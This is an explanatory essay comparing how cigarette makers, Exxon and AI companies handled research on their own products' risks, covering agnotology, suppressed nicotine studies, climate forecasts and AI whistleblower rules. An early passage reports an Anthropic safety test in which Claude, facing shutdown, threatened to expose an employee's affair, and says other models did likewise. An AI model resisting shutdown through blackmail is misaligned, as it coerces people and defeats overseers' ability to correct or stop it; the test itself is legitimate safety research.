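# Tobacco, Exxon and Facebook as precedents for how AI companies handle research on their own risks

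## The warning to AI companies and the ideas behind it

A company often knows more about the dangers of its product than outsiders do, because it makes the product and pays for many of the studies. Internal risk research is a company's own study of the harm its product does or could do. The American cigarette makers, the oil company Exxon and Facebook all did such research, and all were later accused of keeping their findings from the public. Critics now cite them as precedents for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The comparison involves two charges that people often confuse, that AI companies hide what they know about the dangers of their models and that they deliberately avoid learning about them.

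Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has drawn the comparison too. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he explained why he talks so much about what could go wrong with AI. He said companies that stayed silent could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, who knew of dangers and did not talk about them.

Anthropic's researchers showed the programme an example of the kind of finding he had in mind, from internal risk research that the company had published. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* recounts that they gave the company's model, Claude, control of an email account at an invented firm. The emails revealed that the firm was about to shut the system down, and that the one employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude wrote to him threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.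 By Anthropic's account, almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did much the same, and Claude stopped doing it after the company made changes.

Amodei's comparison covers only the first charge, because the cigarette makers in it already knew of the dangers. But CBS News also pointed out that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test for safety. A developer could therefore avoid concealing findings by not doing the research that would produce them. Anthropic had chosen to have about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. It did so under what Amodei called "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in a later podcast interview, quoted in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025).

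Some critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks, whereas the cigarette makers hid them. When the company announced that it had thwarted a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people were using "dubious studies" to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. Others, Rogelberg reports, call the company's openness "safety theater". Amodei answered on CBS that outsiders can verify some of the warnings now, while others depend on how the future turns out. That is fair but incomplete, because a company that publishes one alarming result has not shown what else it has found, and it may have picked the result that suits it.

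### Nelson's "algorithmic agnotology"

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made the fullest case against the companies. She calls their conduct "algorithmic agnotology". Agnotology, a term introduced in the work of the historian Robert Proctor, is the study of how ignorance is produced and maintained.

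Nelson lectured on the subject at the University of Washington in April 2025. The hosts' summary, Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), lists three techniques she says AI companies use to keep the public knowing less than they do. The techniques are technical obscurantism, or answering plain questions with needless complication; selective transparency; and presenting a model's limitations as mysterious when they are systemic, meaning that they result from how the company built and sold the model. According to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology* (2025), Nelson told the audience that this follows the pattern of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and urged them to design policies that confront the doubt instead of accepting it as inevitable.

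A year later, at Harvard, she sharpened the argument by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Her abstract, in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), defines epistemic uncertainty as what people could know with more research, and stochastic uncertainty as what is inherently unknowable. She argues that AI companies blur the two, so that a choice to stay opaque looks like a technical necessity.

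Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but anyone can find out whether it is loaded by throwing it a thousand times. Similarly, chatbots typically choose their words partly at random, so a developer may be unable to predict whether the next answer to a given question will be false, but it can measure the share of false answers over ten thousand questions in an afternoon. A company that responds to a question about that share by saying that single answers are unpredictable is confusing the two in the way Nelson describes.

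The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle every case. Some facts about AI models are knowable in principle, but no amount of funding could establish them this year because nobody has worked out how to measure them. Even for the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers told CBS only that they *think* they know why Claude behaved as it did. In her essay on AI and social science (*Field Theory*, 2026), Nelson grants that machine-learning systems can produce results their developers did not anticipate. She objects that companies then deploy systems they do not fully understand, shield them with proprietary claims, and profit from how hard they are for outsiders to examine.

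According to the Harvard abstract, Nelson's sources are company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature. Historians of the cigarette industry could also quote its internal papers, including a 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product". Public statements can show that a company blurs what is knowable with what is not, but it is much harder to establish that it does so on purpose without seeing what its staff wrote to one another.

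### Three kinds of ignorance, and a strategic use for it

Nelson's argument depends on Proctor's idea that people can create ignorance. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) collects essays on the subject, and Proctor's opening chapter divides ignorance into three kinds. He calls the division somewhat arbitrary and uses it to begin the discussion.

The first is ignorance as a native state, which is what people do not know because they have not learned it yet. Babies start in this state, and so does science, where researchers treat the unknown as a reason to run the next experiment.

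The second is ignorance as a lost realm, or selective choice. Nobody can study everything, so studying one thing means neglecting another. Proctor takes an example from Schiebinger's essay. European trading companies brought home the potato and quinine but left behind the knowledge of plants that local women used to prevent or end pregnancies, because governments that wanted growing populations had no use for it. Perhaps no one decided to suppress that knowledge. Proctor warns that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear, and adds that lost knowledge can stay lost without further effort.

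The third kind is ignorance as a strategic ploy, which somebody creates or maintains on purpose. An everyday example is the trade secret. Three or four people are said to know the formula for Coca-Cola, which the company keeps in a vault in Atlanta. A company can therefore keep people ignorant deliberately without wronging them. Proctor goes further and uses the term "virtuous ignorance" for the kind that comes from limits on dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's testers, for example, check whether Claude could help someone build a biological weapon, and few people would want them to publish the steps that worked. A company can withhold those steps and still tell the public that the danger exists, so the cigarette comparison is about companies that withhold both.

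Scholars have since applied these ideas well beyond tobacco. In *To Know or Better Not to*, the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto traces the same strategies through disputes over global warming, pharmaceuticals and the 2008 financial crisis. She observes that the strategies are ordinary scientific practices turned to another purpose. Honest researchers also stress uncertainty, recruit eminent colleagues and criticise studies they think weak, so a call for more research is not by itself a sign of bad faith. Proctor and Schiebinger's follow-up collection, *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025), covers guns, sugar, meat and deepfakes.

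Proctor's third kind mostly concerns keeping *other* people ignorant, but the sociologist Linsey McGoey also looks at how people benefit from their own ignorance. She introduced the term "strategic ignorance" to sociology in 2007, and defined it to New Humanist as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. For example, a man selling a used car might never let a mechanic inspect it, so that he can truthfully tell buyers he knows of no faults.

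McGoey (2012) describes two ways ignorance was useful in the financial crisis. Before the crash, people's silence about unsettling facts let profitable business continue. Afterwards, the same people pointed to their earlier ignorance to escape liability. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) found in a study of drug regulation that physicians, regulators and manufacturers competed over who could claim to have known least about the safety and efficacy of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure.

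The law does not always protect companies that avoid learning about their risks. American courts apply a principle, informally called the "ostrich instruction", that deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence. McGoey cites the convictions of executives at the energy company Enron, whose direct part in the fraud was unclear, but considers Enron a fairly isolated case. In civil suits, a maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it did not know about but should have. Not investigating a risk therefore protects a company less if someone can later show that it should have investigated.

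### Four things a company can do

McGoey applies her term broadly, both to Tony Blair's part in halting a bribery investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems and to companies that hide evidence they already have. Her *Strategic unknowns* (2012) covers knowledge that people deflect, obscure, conceal or magnify. Judging a particular company is easier if these behaviors are split into separate acts. Suppose the staff of an AI developer suspect that long nightly conversations with its chatbot make lonely users lonelier. The company can do four things short of telling the public.

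1. It never runs the study. No one compares heavy users with light ones, and the company can truthfully say that it knows of no such harm.
2. It stops the study. Researchers recruit two thousand users, the first month's numbers look bad, and a manager ends the project.
3. It keeps the result secret. The researchers finish, and ten people receive the report with an instruction not to forward it.
4. It denies the result in public. With the report on file, a spokesman tells journalists that there is no evidence of any such effect.

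Only the first is choosing not to know. Stopping a study comes close, especially if the order arrives before any data do, and McGoey's BAE example shows that she would count it. But by then the company has written down its suspicion and started to look. Stopping a study therefore belongs with secrecy as a form of suppression, which means stopping, hiding or burying research that someone has begun or finished. Public denial can accompany either choosing not to know or suppression, and it can also target outsiders' findings. Denial meant to make a well-supported finding look unsettled is manufactured doubt.

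The spokesman's claim that "there is no evidence" is a lie if the report exists. If the company never ran the study, the claim is true but may mislead the public just as badly.

The four acts also leave different evidence. Anyone who obtains a secret report can compare it with the company's public denials in the newspapers. A cancelled project leaves a budget line and some annoyed researchers. A study that nobody ran may leave nothing at all, which makes the charge of choosing not to know the hardest to prove and the easiest to make carelessly. Every company leaves most possible studies undone, and most of those gaps are Proctor's second kind, the ordinary by-product of attention to something else. To support the charge, a critic needs some sign that the company had reason to suspect harm, had the means to check, and held back because of what it might find. A rejected proposal with a lawyer's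 note about liability would be enough. A record of measuring nearly everything else about users, but not whether the product hurts them, would be weaker evidence.

### Four questions for each case

Any claim that a company behaved "like Big Tobacco" means little without answers to four questions. What did the company know, and how certain was it? Which of the four things did it do? Could outsiders find out for themselves? What made the matter public?

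Proctor observes that the question in product liability suits is often "Who knew what, and when?" How firmly a company knew something matters as much as when it knew. Fernández Pinto quotes the epidemiologist David Michaels, who says that scientists are rarely certain and judge by the weight of the evidence. By that standard, one employee's worried email falls well short of a finding, but a company with several consistent studies cannot use remaining doubt as an excuse. A company may also publish freely while the news is good and turn secretive later.

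The answer to the third question determines how much a company can hide by staying silent. If any university laboratory can test the product, secrecy only delays the discovery of its risks. But secrecy may keep everyone else from ever learning of them when the evidence exists only in the company's records of its users or in a model it has not released.

Internal research can become public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents, or through an employee who copies the files, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. Both routes are far less effective when the research was never done. They also skew the historical record, because the famous precedents are all cases in which the documents got out. McGoey told New Humanist that the most successful examples of strategic ignorance are those that no one can ever detect.

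## Tobacco companies and the research they stopped or hid

In December 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice caused tumors. On December 14 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and three weeks later ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health. The money went through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

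At first the companies could point to real gaps in the evidence. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal government's fraud case against the industry, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists had reached no consensus before the Surgeon General's 1964 report. But she also found that the companies began their joint campaign of denial in the 1950s, when they already recognized a link between smoking and disease in their internal documents.

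Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, produced the "Doubt is our product" memo in 1969, five years after the Surgeon General's report. The memo called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Three years later Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the approach to his boss as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a passage of the court's opinion reproduced by SourceWatch. This kind of doubt is hard to refute because the speaker never commits to a false statement.

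### Animal research and the lawyers

Cigarette makers could use animal tests to study whether their smoke caused disease. In November 1968 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, wrote a memo urging the company to do more biological research of its own. He referred to a "gentlemen's agreement" in the industry against such work, and said he had reason to believe that some rivals were expanding their biological studies anyway.

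*Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D* discusses the memo along with other documents. Harris, an economist and doctor whom the government paid $400 an hour as an expert witness, had to judge whether the companies had competed or colluded. The distinction matters because a company gains little by avoiding the research unless all its competitors avoid it too. Otherwise, one of them may run the experiment, find a safer design and advertise it.

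If the companies had such an agreement, it is the clearest case in the tobacco record of choosing not to know, because they had reason to suspect harm and the means to check. But Wakeham's memo is also evidence that the agreement was failing. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* traces the companies' animal research back to at least the 1960s, when they were trying to identify and remove the chemicals that caused cancer. R.J. Reynolds had its own animal laboratory in North Carolina until 1970, when it suppressed that work by closing the unit and dismissing about two dozen staff.

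Philip Morris moved its most sensitive work abroad. In 1971 it bought INBIFO, a biological research institute in Cologne, and SourceWatch's *Thomas S Osdene* describes the purchase as secret. The year before, Joseph Cullman, who ran the company, had written that contracting out such research in Europe carried little risk of repercussions in the United States. By the 1980s the company routinely analysed smoke, tested it on cells and exposed rodents to it, and it refined these methods at INBIFO and at a laboratory in Belgium.

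Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later studied Philip Morris's internal reports. They found that INBIFO's experiments in the 1980s had shown that smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is about four times as toxic per gram as the smoke the smoker inhales. Philip Morris had not published the result, although it was directly relevant to the dispute over second-hand smoke.

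INBIFO is therefore a case of hidden research. The company wanted the results, but not in its American files, where a plaintiff's lawyer could demand them. A handwritten note attributed to Thomas Osdene, the company's director of research, contains instructions to send documents to Cologne and to mail important letters to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. Such an arrangement can keep executives in New York from learning the results of research their company paid for, which helps them if they have to testify.

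Lawyers also helped decide which studies the industry funded. In her introduction, reprinted in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that they directed scientists on "what research they should and should not undertake" and vetted papers before publication. Her opinion has long sections on the Council's "Special Projects" and on accounts that the lawyers controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003), arguing one side of the lawsuit, had gone further in its proposed findings and alleged, company by company, that six manufacturers approved the lawyers' recommendations.

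By these accounts, the lawyers helped their clients avoid learning about risks and suppress what they had learned. The lawyers also commissioned research when it suited them. In March 1994 Philip Morris's law firm, Covington & Burling, ordered a report on cigarette additives from six toxicologists, who concluded that the ingredients were not hazardous as used.

### DeNoble's rats

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. He testified in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* that the company wanted a chemical relative of nicotine that would keep its rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart. He read the project's files back to about 1970 and found that all the work rested on the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain. He said he never heard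 anyone at the company seriously challenge that premise.

His best-known experiment used 18 rats. Each had a tube into a vein and two levers, one that delivered a dose of nicotine and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more, and kept at it for as long as the drug was available. When he lowered the dose, they pressed more often. He then gave some of them mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and they did not take the nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, kept taking it, so nicotine's effects in the brain were driving the behavior.

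DeNoble did not think this proved that nicotine was addictive. Rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine, although they also have only a mild interest in alcohol. When he took nicotine away from rats that had been receiving it regularly, their behavior didn't change, and scientists at the time regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of drug dependence. In a 1983 memo, a manager called that result the most important one for the company and the industry. The withdrawal study was also the only one his superiors encouraged him to publish.

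Philip Morris executives were keen to learn more in private. DeNoble's team found that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect. Rats would work for a mixture of the two even when each dose was too small to interest them on its own. For a time, staff had to call acetaldehyde by a code name, E-44. Executives in New York then asked which ratio of nicotine to acetaldehyde rats found most rewarding. DeNoble does not know whether the company ever used the answer in a cigarette.

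His superiors at Philip Morris also asked him to review public health bodies' statements on addiction as if he were an outside academic, leaving out anything learned in the company's laboratories. They wanted a reply ready in case someone had to answer in public, and his review would let a spokesman give one that sounded scientific.

In January 1983 the company allowed DeNoble to submit the lever study to the journal *Psychopharmacology*. The journal accepted the paper and scheduled it for September, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. By then lawyers had been copying the laboratory's records for months, and DeNoble says his managers had explained that the industry faced lawsuits. In November the president of Philip Morris USA, Shep Pollack, came to watch the rats and asked whether the result meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

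On April 5, 1984, the company closed the laboratory, three months after telling DeNoble to expand it. A manager ordered him to switch off the equipment, end the experiments and kill the animals. He remembers being told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the cages and the data were gone.

DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In 1985 he asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and the company refused. He and his colleague Paul Mele presented some of the work at a conference the next year anyway, and a Philip Morris lawyer wrote that DeNoble had broken his agreement. After a second talk the lawyer wrote again, threatening action over any further breach. DeNoble had already sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. One had gone to press, but he withdrew the other, the lever study,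 for the second time, and it never appeared in a journal.

When investigators from the Food and Drug Administration contacted DeNoble in early 1994, he told them he was bound to secrecy. That April the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Henry Waxman's House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. At the same hearing Philip Morris said it would release DeNoble from his secrecy agreement, and on April 28 he told the subcommittee about the rats, the withdrawn paper and the closed laboratory.

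DeNoble testified some twenty years after the events, and the reason he gives for the closure depends on his memory of a conversation. But the company's memo confirms the restrictions on his reports, and its letters confirm the threats. Outsiders could also do this kind of research. At least three papers on rats taking nicotine had appeared before DeNoble's, although he thought their methods were weaker. In 1989 William Corrigall and Kathleen Coen, in Toronto, also showed that rats will work for nicotine. Philip Morris had kept its result unpublished for about six years, while its lawyers could keep treating the question as open.

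### The Kessler opinion

DeNoble's evidence was part of the government's case against nine manufacturers and two industry bodies. The government had sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial with 84 witnesses, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She wrote that they had known many of the facts for at least 50 years and had denied them throughout.

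She found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she held that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. DeNoble had ended his testimony with a similar accusation, that Philip Morris abandoned research that could have made its product safer.

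Not every company took part in all of the conduct. According to a finding quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), "different Defendants, at different times" engaged in it over about fifty years, and one motive was protection from legal claims.

The companies argued that their 1998 settlement with the states, which restricted their marketing, left no reasonable likelihood of future fraud. Kessler held that the settlement alone did not remove that likelihood. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argues that the government had not met the racketeering law's requirements for either liability or the remedies it wanted. On appeal, the companies also contested the proof that they had intended to deceive. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling,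 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The government could not count on getting all the documents, even with a court's power to demand them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that in 2004 Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million and barred eleven of its senior executives and officers from testifying because they had violated her order to preserve evidence.

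### Industry money in AI research

The Council for Tobacco Research gave cigarette makers influence over scientists they did not employ. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) argues that large technology companies now have similar influence over academic AI research. Its title plays on Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris scheme to recruit scientists who would dispute the harm of second-hand smoke.

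The Abdallas examined the CVs of 135 computer science professors working on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, looking for money from any of 14 technology companies. They could not tell whether 52 of the professors had received any. Of the other 83, 58 percent (48 professors) had received a grant, fellowship or similar funding at some point. The share was the same among the 33 who had written about AI ethics. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs, internships and the like, 32 of those 33 had some financial tie to the companies.

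These figures show that the ties are common, at least at four elite universities. They count a student fellowship from fifteen years ago the same as a current grant, and they don't show whether the money changed anyone's findings. Testing that requires comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, which the Abdallas don't do for AI. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero made that comparison for tobacco in 1998, using 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 articles by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

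Nor would one catch everything, because funding can influence which questions researchers ask as well as the answers they reach. A professor who depends on a company for money or computing power may never propose a study that would embarrass it, so nobody has to reject it. The Abdallas found these ties on public CVs, whereas Kessler found that the cigarette companies' lawyers often hid who was paying scientists friendly to the industry.

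### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI's exit agreement is a closer AI counterpart to DeNoble's lifelong agreement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to agree never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

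OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

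OpenAI's terms were broader than DeNoble's in one respect, because a promise not to criticize the company also covers opinions based on public information, while Philip Morris claimed control of research done in its laboratories. But Philip Morris used its agreement to keep a particular finding out of a journal, and no comparable case has come to light at OpenAI. OpenAI's agreements show that it had a means of silencing staff, but they are not evidence that it had a study like DeNoble's to hide.

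In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks are not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff from criticizing them over risks, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail.

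California turned some of this into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law forbids developers of the models that require the most computing power to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts to prevent them from reporting it. It protects employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk" or has broken the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

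These rules would protect an AI researcher who took such a concern to a federal agency, as DeNoble eventually did, but not one who took it to a journal or a conference, as he did first. Protection also depends on the kind of risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A finding that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would not qualify, and neither would addiction to a product whose users die separately.

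The rules took effect on January 1, 2026. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The act requires California's attorney general to produce a summary of employees' reports each year, with the first due in 2027.

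## Exxon's climate forecasts and the campaign of doubt

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect, the warming that occurs when carbon dioxide and other gases trap heat in the atmosphere. He included a graph that the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. had published four months earlier, which suggested that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

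Exxon then started its own research. In 1979 it fitted instruments to a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the surface water along its route. Nobody knew how much of the gas the oceans absorbed and how much would therefore stay in the atmosphere. The company worked with scientists from Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory and spent about a million dollars. It ended the measurements in 1982 and concentrated on computer modelling.

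That year Exxon's research arm widely circulated a briefing on the greenhouse effect among managers. The briefing, marked as proprietary and for company use only, contained a graph of future warming that Exxon's scientists had produced for the Corporate Planning Department. Brian Flannery, an Exxon scientist, also worked with Martin Hoffert of New York University on a simplified model of the Earth's heat balance to learn how much the oceans would delay warming by storing heat. He and Hoffert published their results in 1985 in a volume from the U.S. Department of Energy. Flannery described the company's modelling to colleagues as "state of the art".

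Exxon had reason to suspect harm and paid people to investigate. Its researchers wrote or co-wrote dozens of peer-reviewed papers on the climate, so the company did not hide the science, but it kept the advice to management private.

### Scoring the forecasts

Journalists at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times brought Exxon's internal documents to wide attention in 2015. Most readers quoted their wording, but nobody systematically checked the numbers until 2023, when *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed.

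"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for forecasts of temperature over time that also gave the carbon dioxide levels behind them. Seven internal memos and five published papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, qualified, and together they contained 16 forecasts. The paper digitized the graphs and compared each forecast with measured temperatures from its publication date to 2019, or to the forecast's last year if that came sooner.

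The researchers tested Exxon's forecasts in two ways. The first compared the forecast warming per decade with the actual warming. The second also accounted for differences in radiative forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases in watts per square metre, because a scientist in 1982 could get the physics right and still misjudge how much coal the world would burn. It divided the warming by the change in forcing. Multiplying the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the warming that the forecast implies for each doubling. A forecast counted as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

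Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the simple test and 12 passed the corrected one. Several forecasts came from the same graph, with high, middle and low assumptions about emissions. Counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12 passing the simple test and 9 of 12 passing the corrected one. The paper's headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these pass rates. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Eighteen academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C.

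The paper also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than predicting no warming scores below zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67 percent on both comparisons, against 69 percent for the independent ones. Forecasts from models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves, usually with academics, averaged 72 to 75 percent.

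The averages need some qualification. A forecast with wide error bars passes the accuracy test more easily than a precise one. The widely reproduced 1982 graph had a skill score of 82 percent on the simple comparison but narrowly failed the accuracy test. A forecast from Black's 1977 briefing exaggerated the warming, and on the corrected comparison it did worse than a forecast of no warming. Exxon's scientists had reproduced four of the 16 forecasts from other people's work, so those four are evidence of what the company's staff had read rather than how well they could model.

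The uncertainty that Exxon's scientists reported is better evidence of how sure they were at the time than the later success of their forecasts, because a forecast can turn out right even if the forecaster was unsure of it. Their margin of error was about 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for independent academics, and the range never included zero human-caused warming.

The finding that Exxon knew as much as academic scientists also weakens the accusation that it hid a discovery about the climate. If the company's forecasts matched those in the journals, it had no secret comparable to DeNoble's unpublished rat experiment, so the case against it has to be based on what it told the public.

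### Advertisements and the company's defense

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, who ran ExxonMobil after Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. According to Supran and colleagues, the company's own 1982 graph implied a difference of 1.3°C.

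The company's scientists had also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation, and their median estimate across eleven documents was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that scientific uncertainty limited anyone's ability to measure the human role.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)*, had already measured this gap between private and public statements. They read 187 documents and recorded the position each took on whether climate change is real and caused by people. About 80 percent of both the internal documents and the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that it is. Among the "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times written to look like opinion columns, 12 percent acknowledged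 it and 81 percent expressed doubt. They also found 24 documents, none of them advertorials, that discussed "stranded assets", meaning oil and gas that the company might never be able to sell if governments limited emissions.

When the first newspaper reports appeared, ExxonMobil called the allegations false and "deliberately cherry-picked", and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds. This prompted Supran and Oreskes to begin their study. They explained in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an op-ed that Harvard University reposted, that they had read the documents and drawn their own conclusions.

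Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment attacking the result in the same journal, and the company commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, who had written a textbook on this kind of content analysis. The critics objected that the researchers had classified the documents themselves instead of using independent readers. They also pointed out that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Most of the internal research came from Exxon and many of the advertisements came from Mobil, so part of the gap between the two could be a difference between companies.

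The point about Mobil was fair. Supran and Oreskes answered the critics in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). In an addendum that year, they added more advertisements, treated the companies separately and stood by their conclusion. The merged company's statements after 1999 are enough to support that conclusion, because by then the same firm employed the climate scientists and bought the advertisements.

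Supran and Oreskes are also not neutral. They have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in them, as they disclosed in the 2023 paper. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard funded the work by Supran and colleagues. These ties are a reason to check their figures, which anyone can do because the documents and temperature records are in public archives.

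ExxonMobil's best-known victory came in a New York court in December 2019. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading investors about how it planned for future limits on emissions, by telling them it used one projected cost of carbon while its staff used lower figures. New York's securities law did not require the state to prove an intent to deceive. But after a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not shown that any reasonable investor would have been misled. He added that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change.

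When the 2023 study came out, Exxon said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and cited Ostrager's ruling. But Ostrager ruled only on what the company had told shareholders about its accounts in the 2010s, not on whether it had misled the public about climate science.

### *Merchants of Doubt*

The tobacco industry had already developed the public strategy that Exxon used. The cigarette makers' 1969 memo described doubt as a product, and some of the same people later helped other industries spread it. Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway told their story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010).

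They focus on a few eminent American physicists who had worked on weapons or space programs during the Cold War. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, began advising the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds in 1979 and helped it distribute $45 million for medical research. He later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which defended Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield and then turned to disputing global warming. Fred Singer questioned the evidence on acid rain and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He also disputed global warming and, in the 1990s, attacked the Environmental Protection Agency's findings on second-hand smoke.

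None of them specialized in all these subjects. According to Oreskes and Conway, on every subject they demanded more certainty than science can give, promoted the few dissenters and insisted that journalists give both sides equal space. They also attacked individual researchers. In 1996 Seitz accused Benjamin Santer, a lead author on the United Nations panel's latest report, of corrupting the review process by changing a chapter after scientists had approved it. Santer had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the panel's procedures required.

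Oreskes and Conway worked from the tobacco archives, government records and the letters of Seitz and his allies. These sources show that industry provided money, but they do not think money is enough to explain the campaign. In their account, Seitz and his allies were fierce anti-communists who believed that environmental regulation would lead to socialism, and fought it as they had fought the Soviet Union. If that is right, taking away the corporate funding would have weakened the campaign without ending it.

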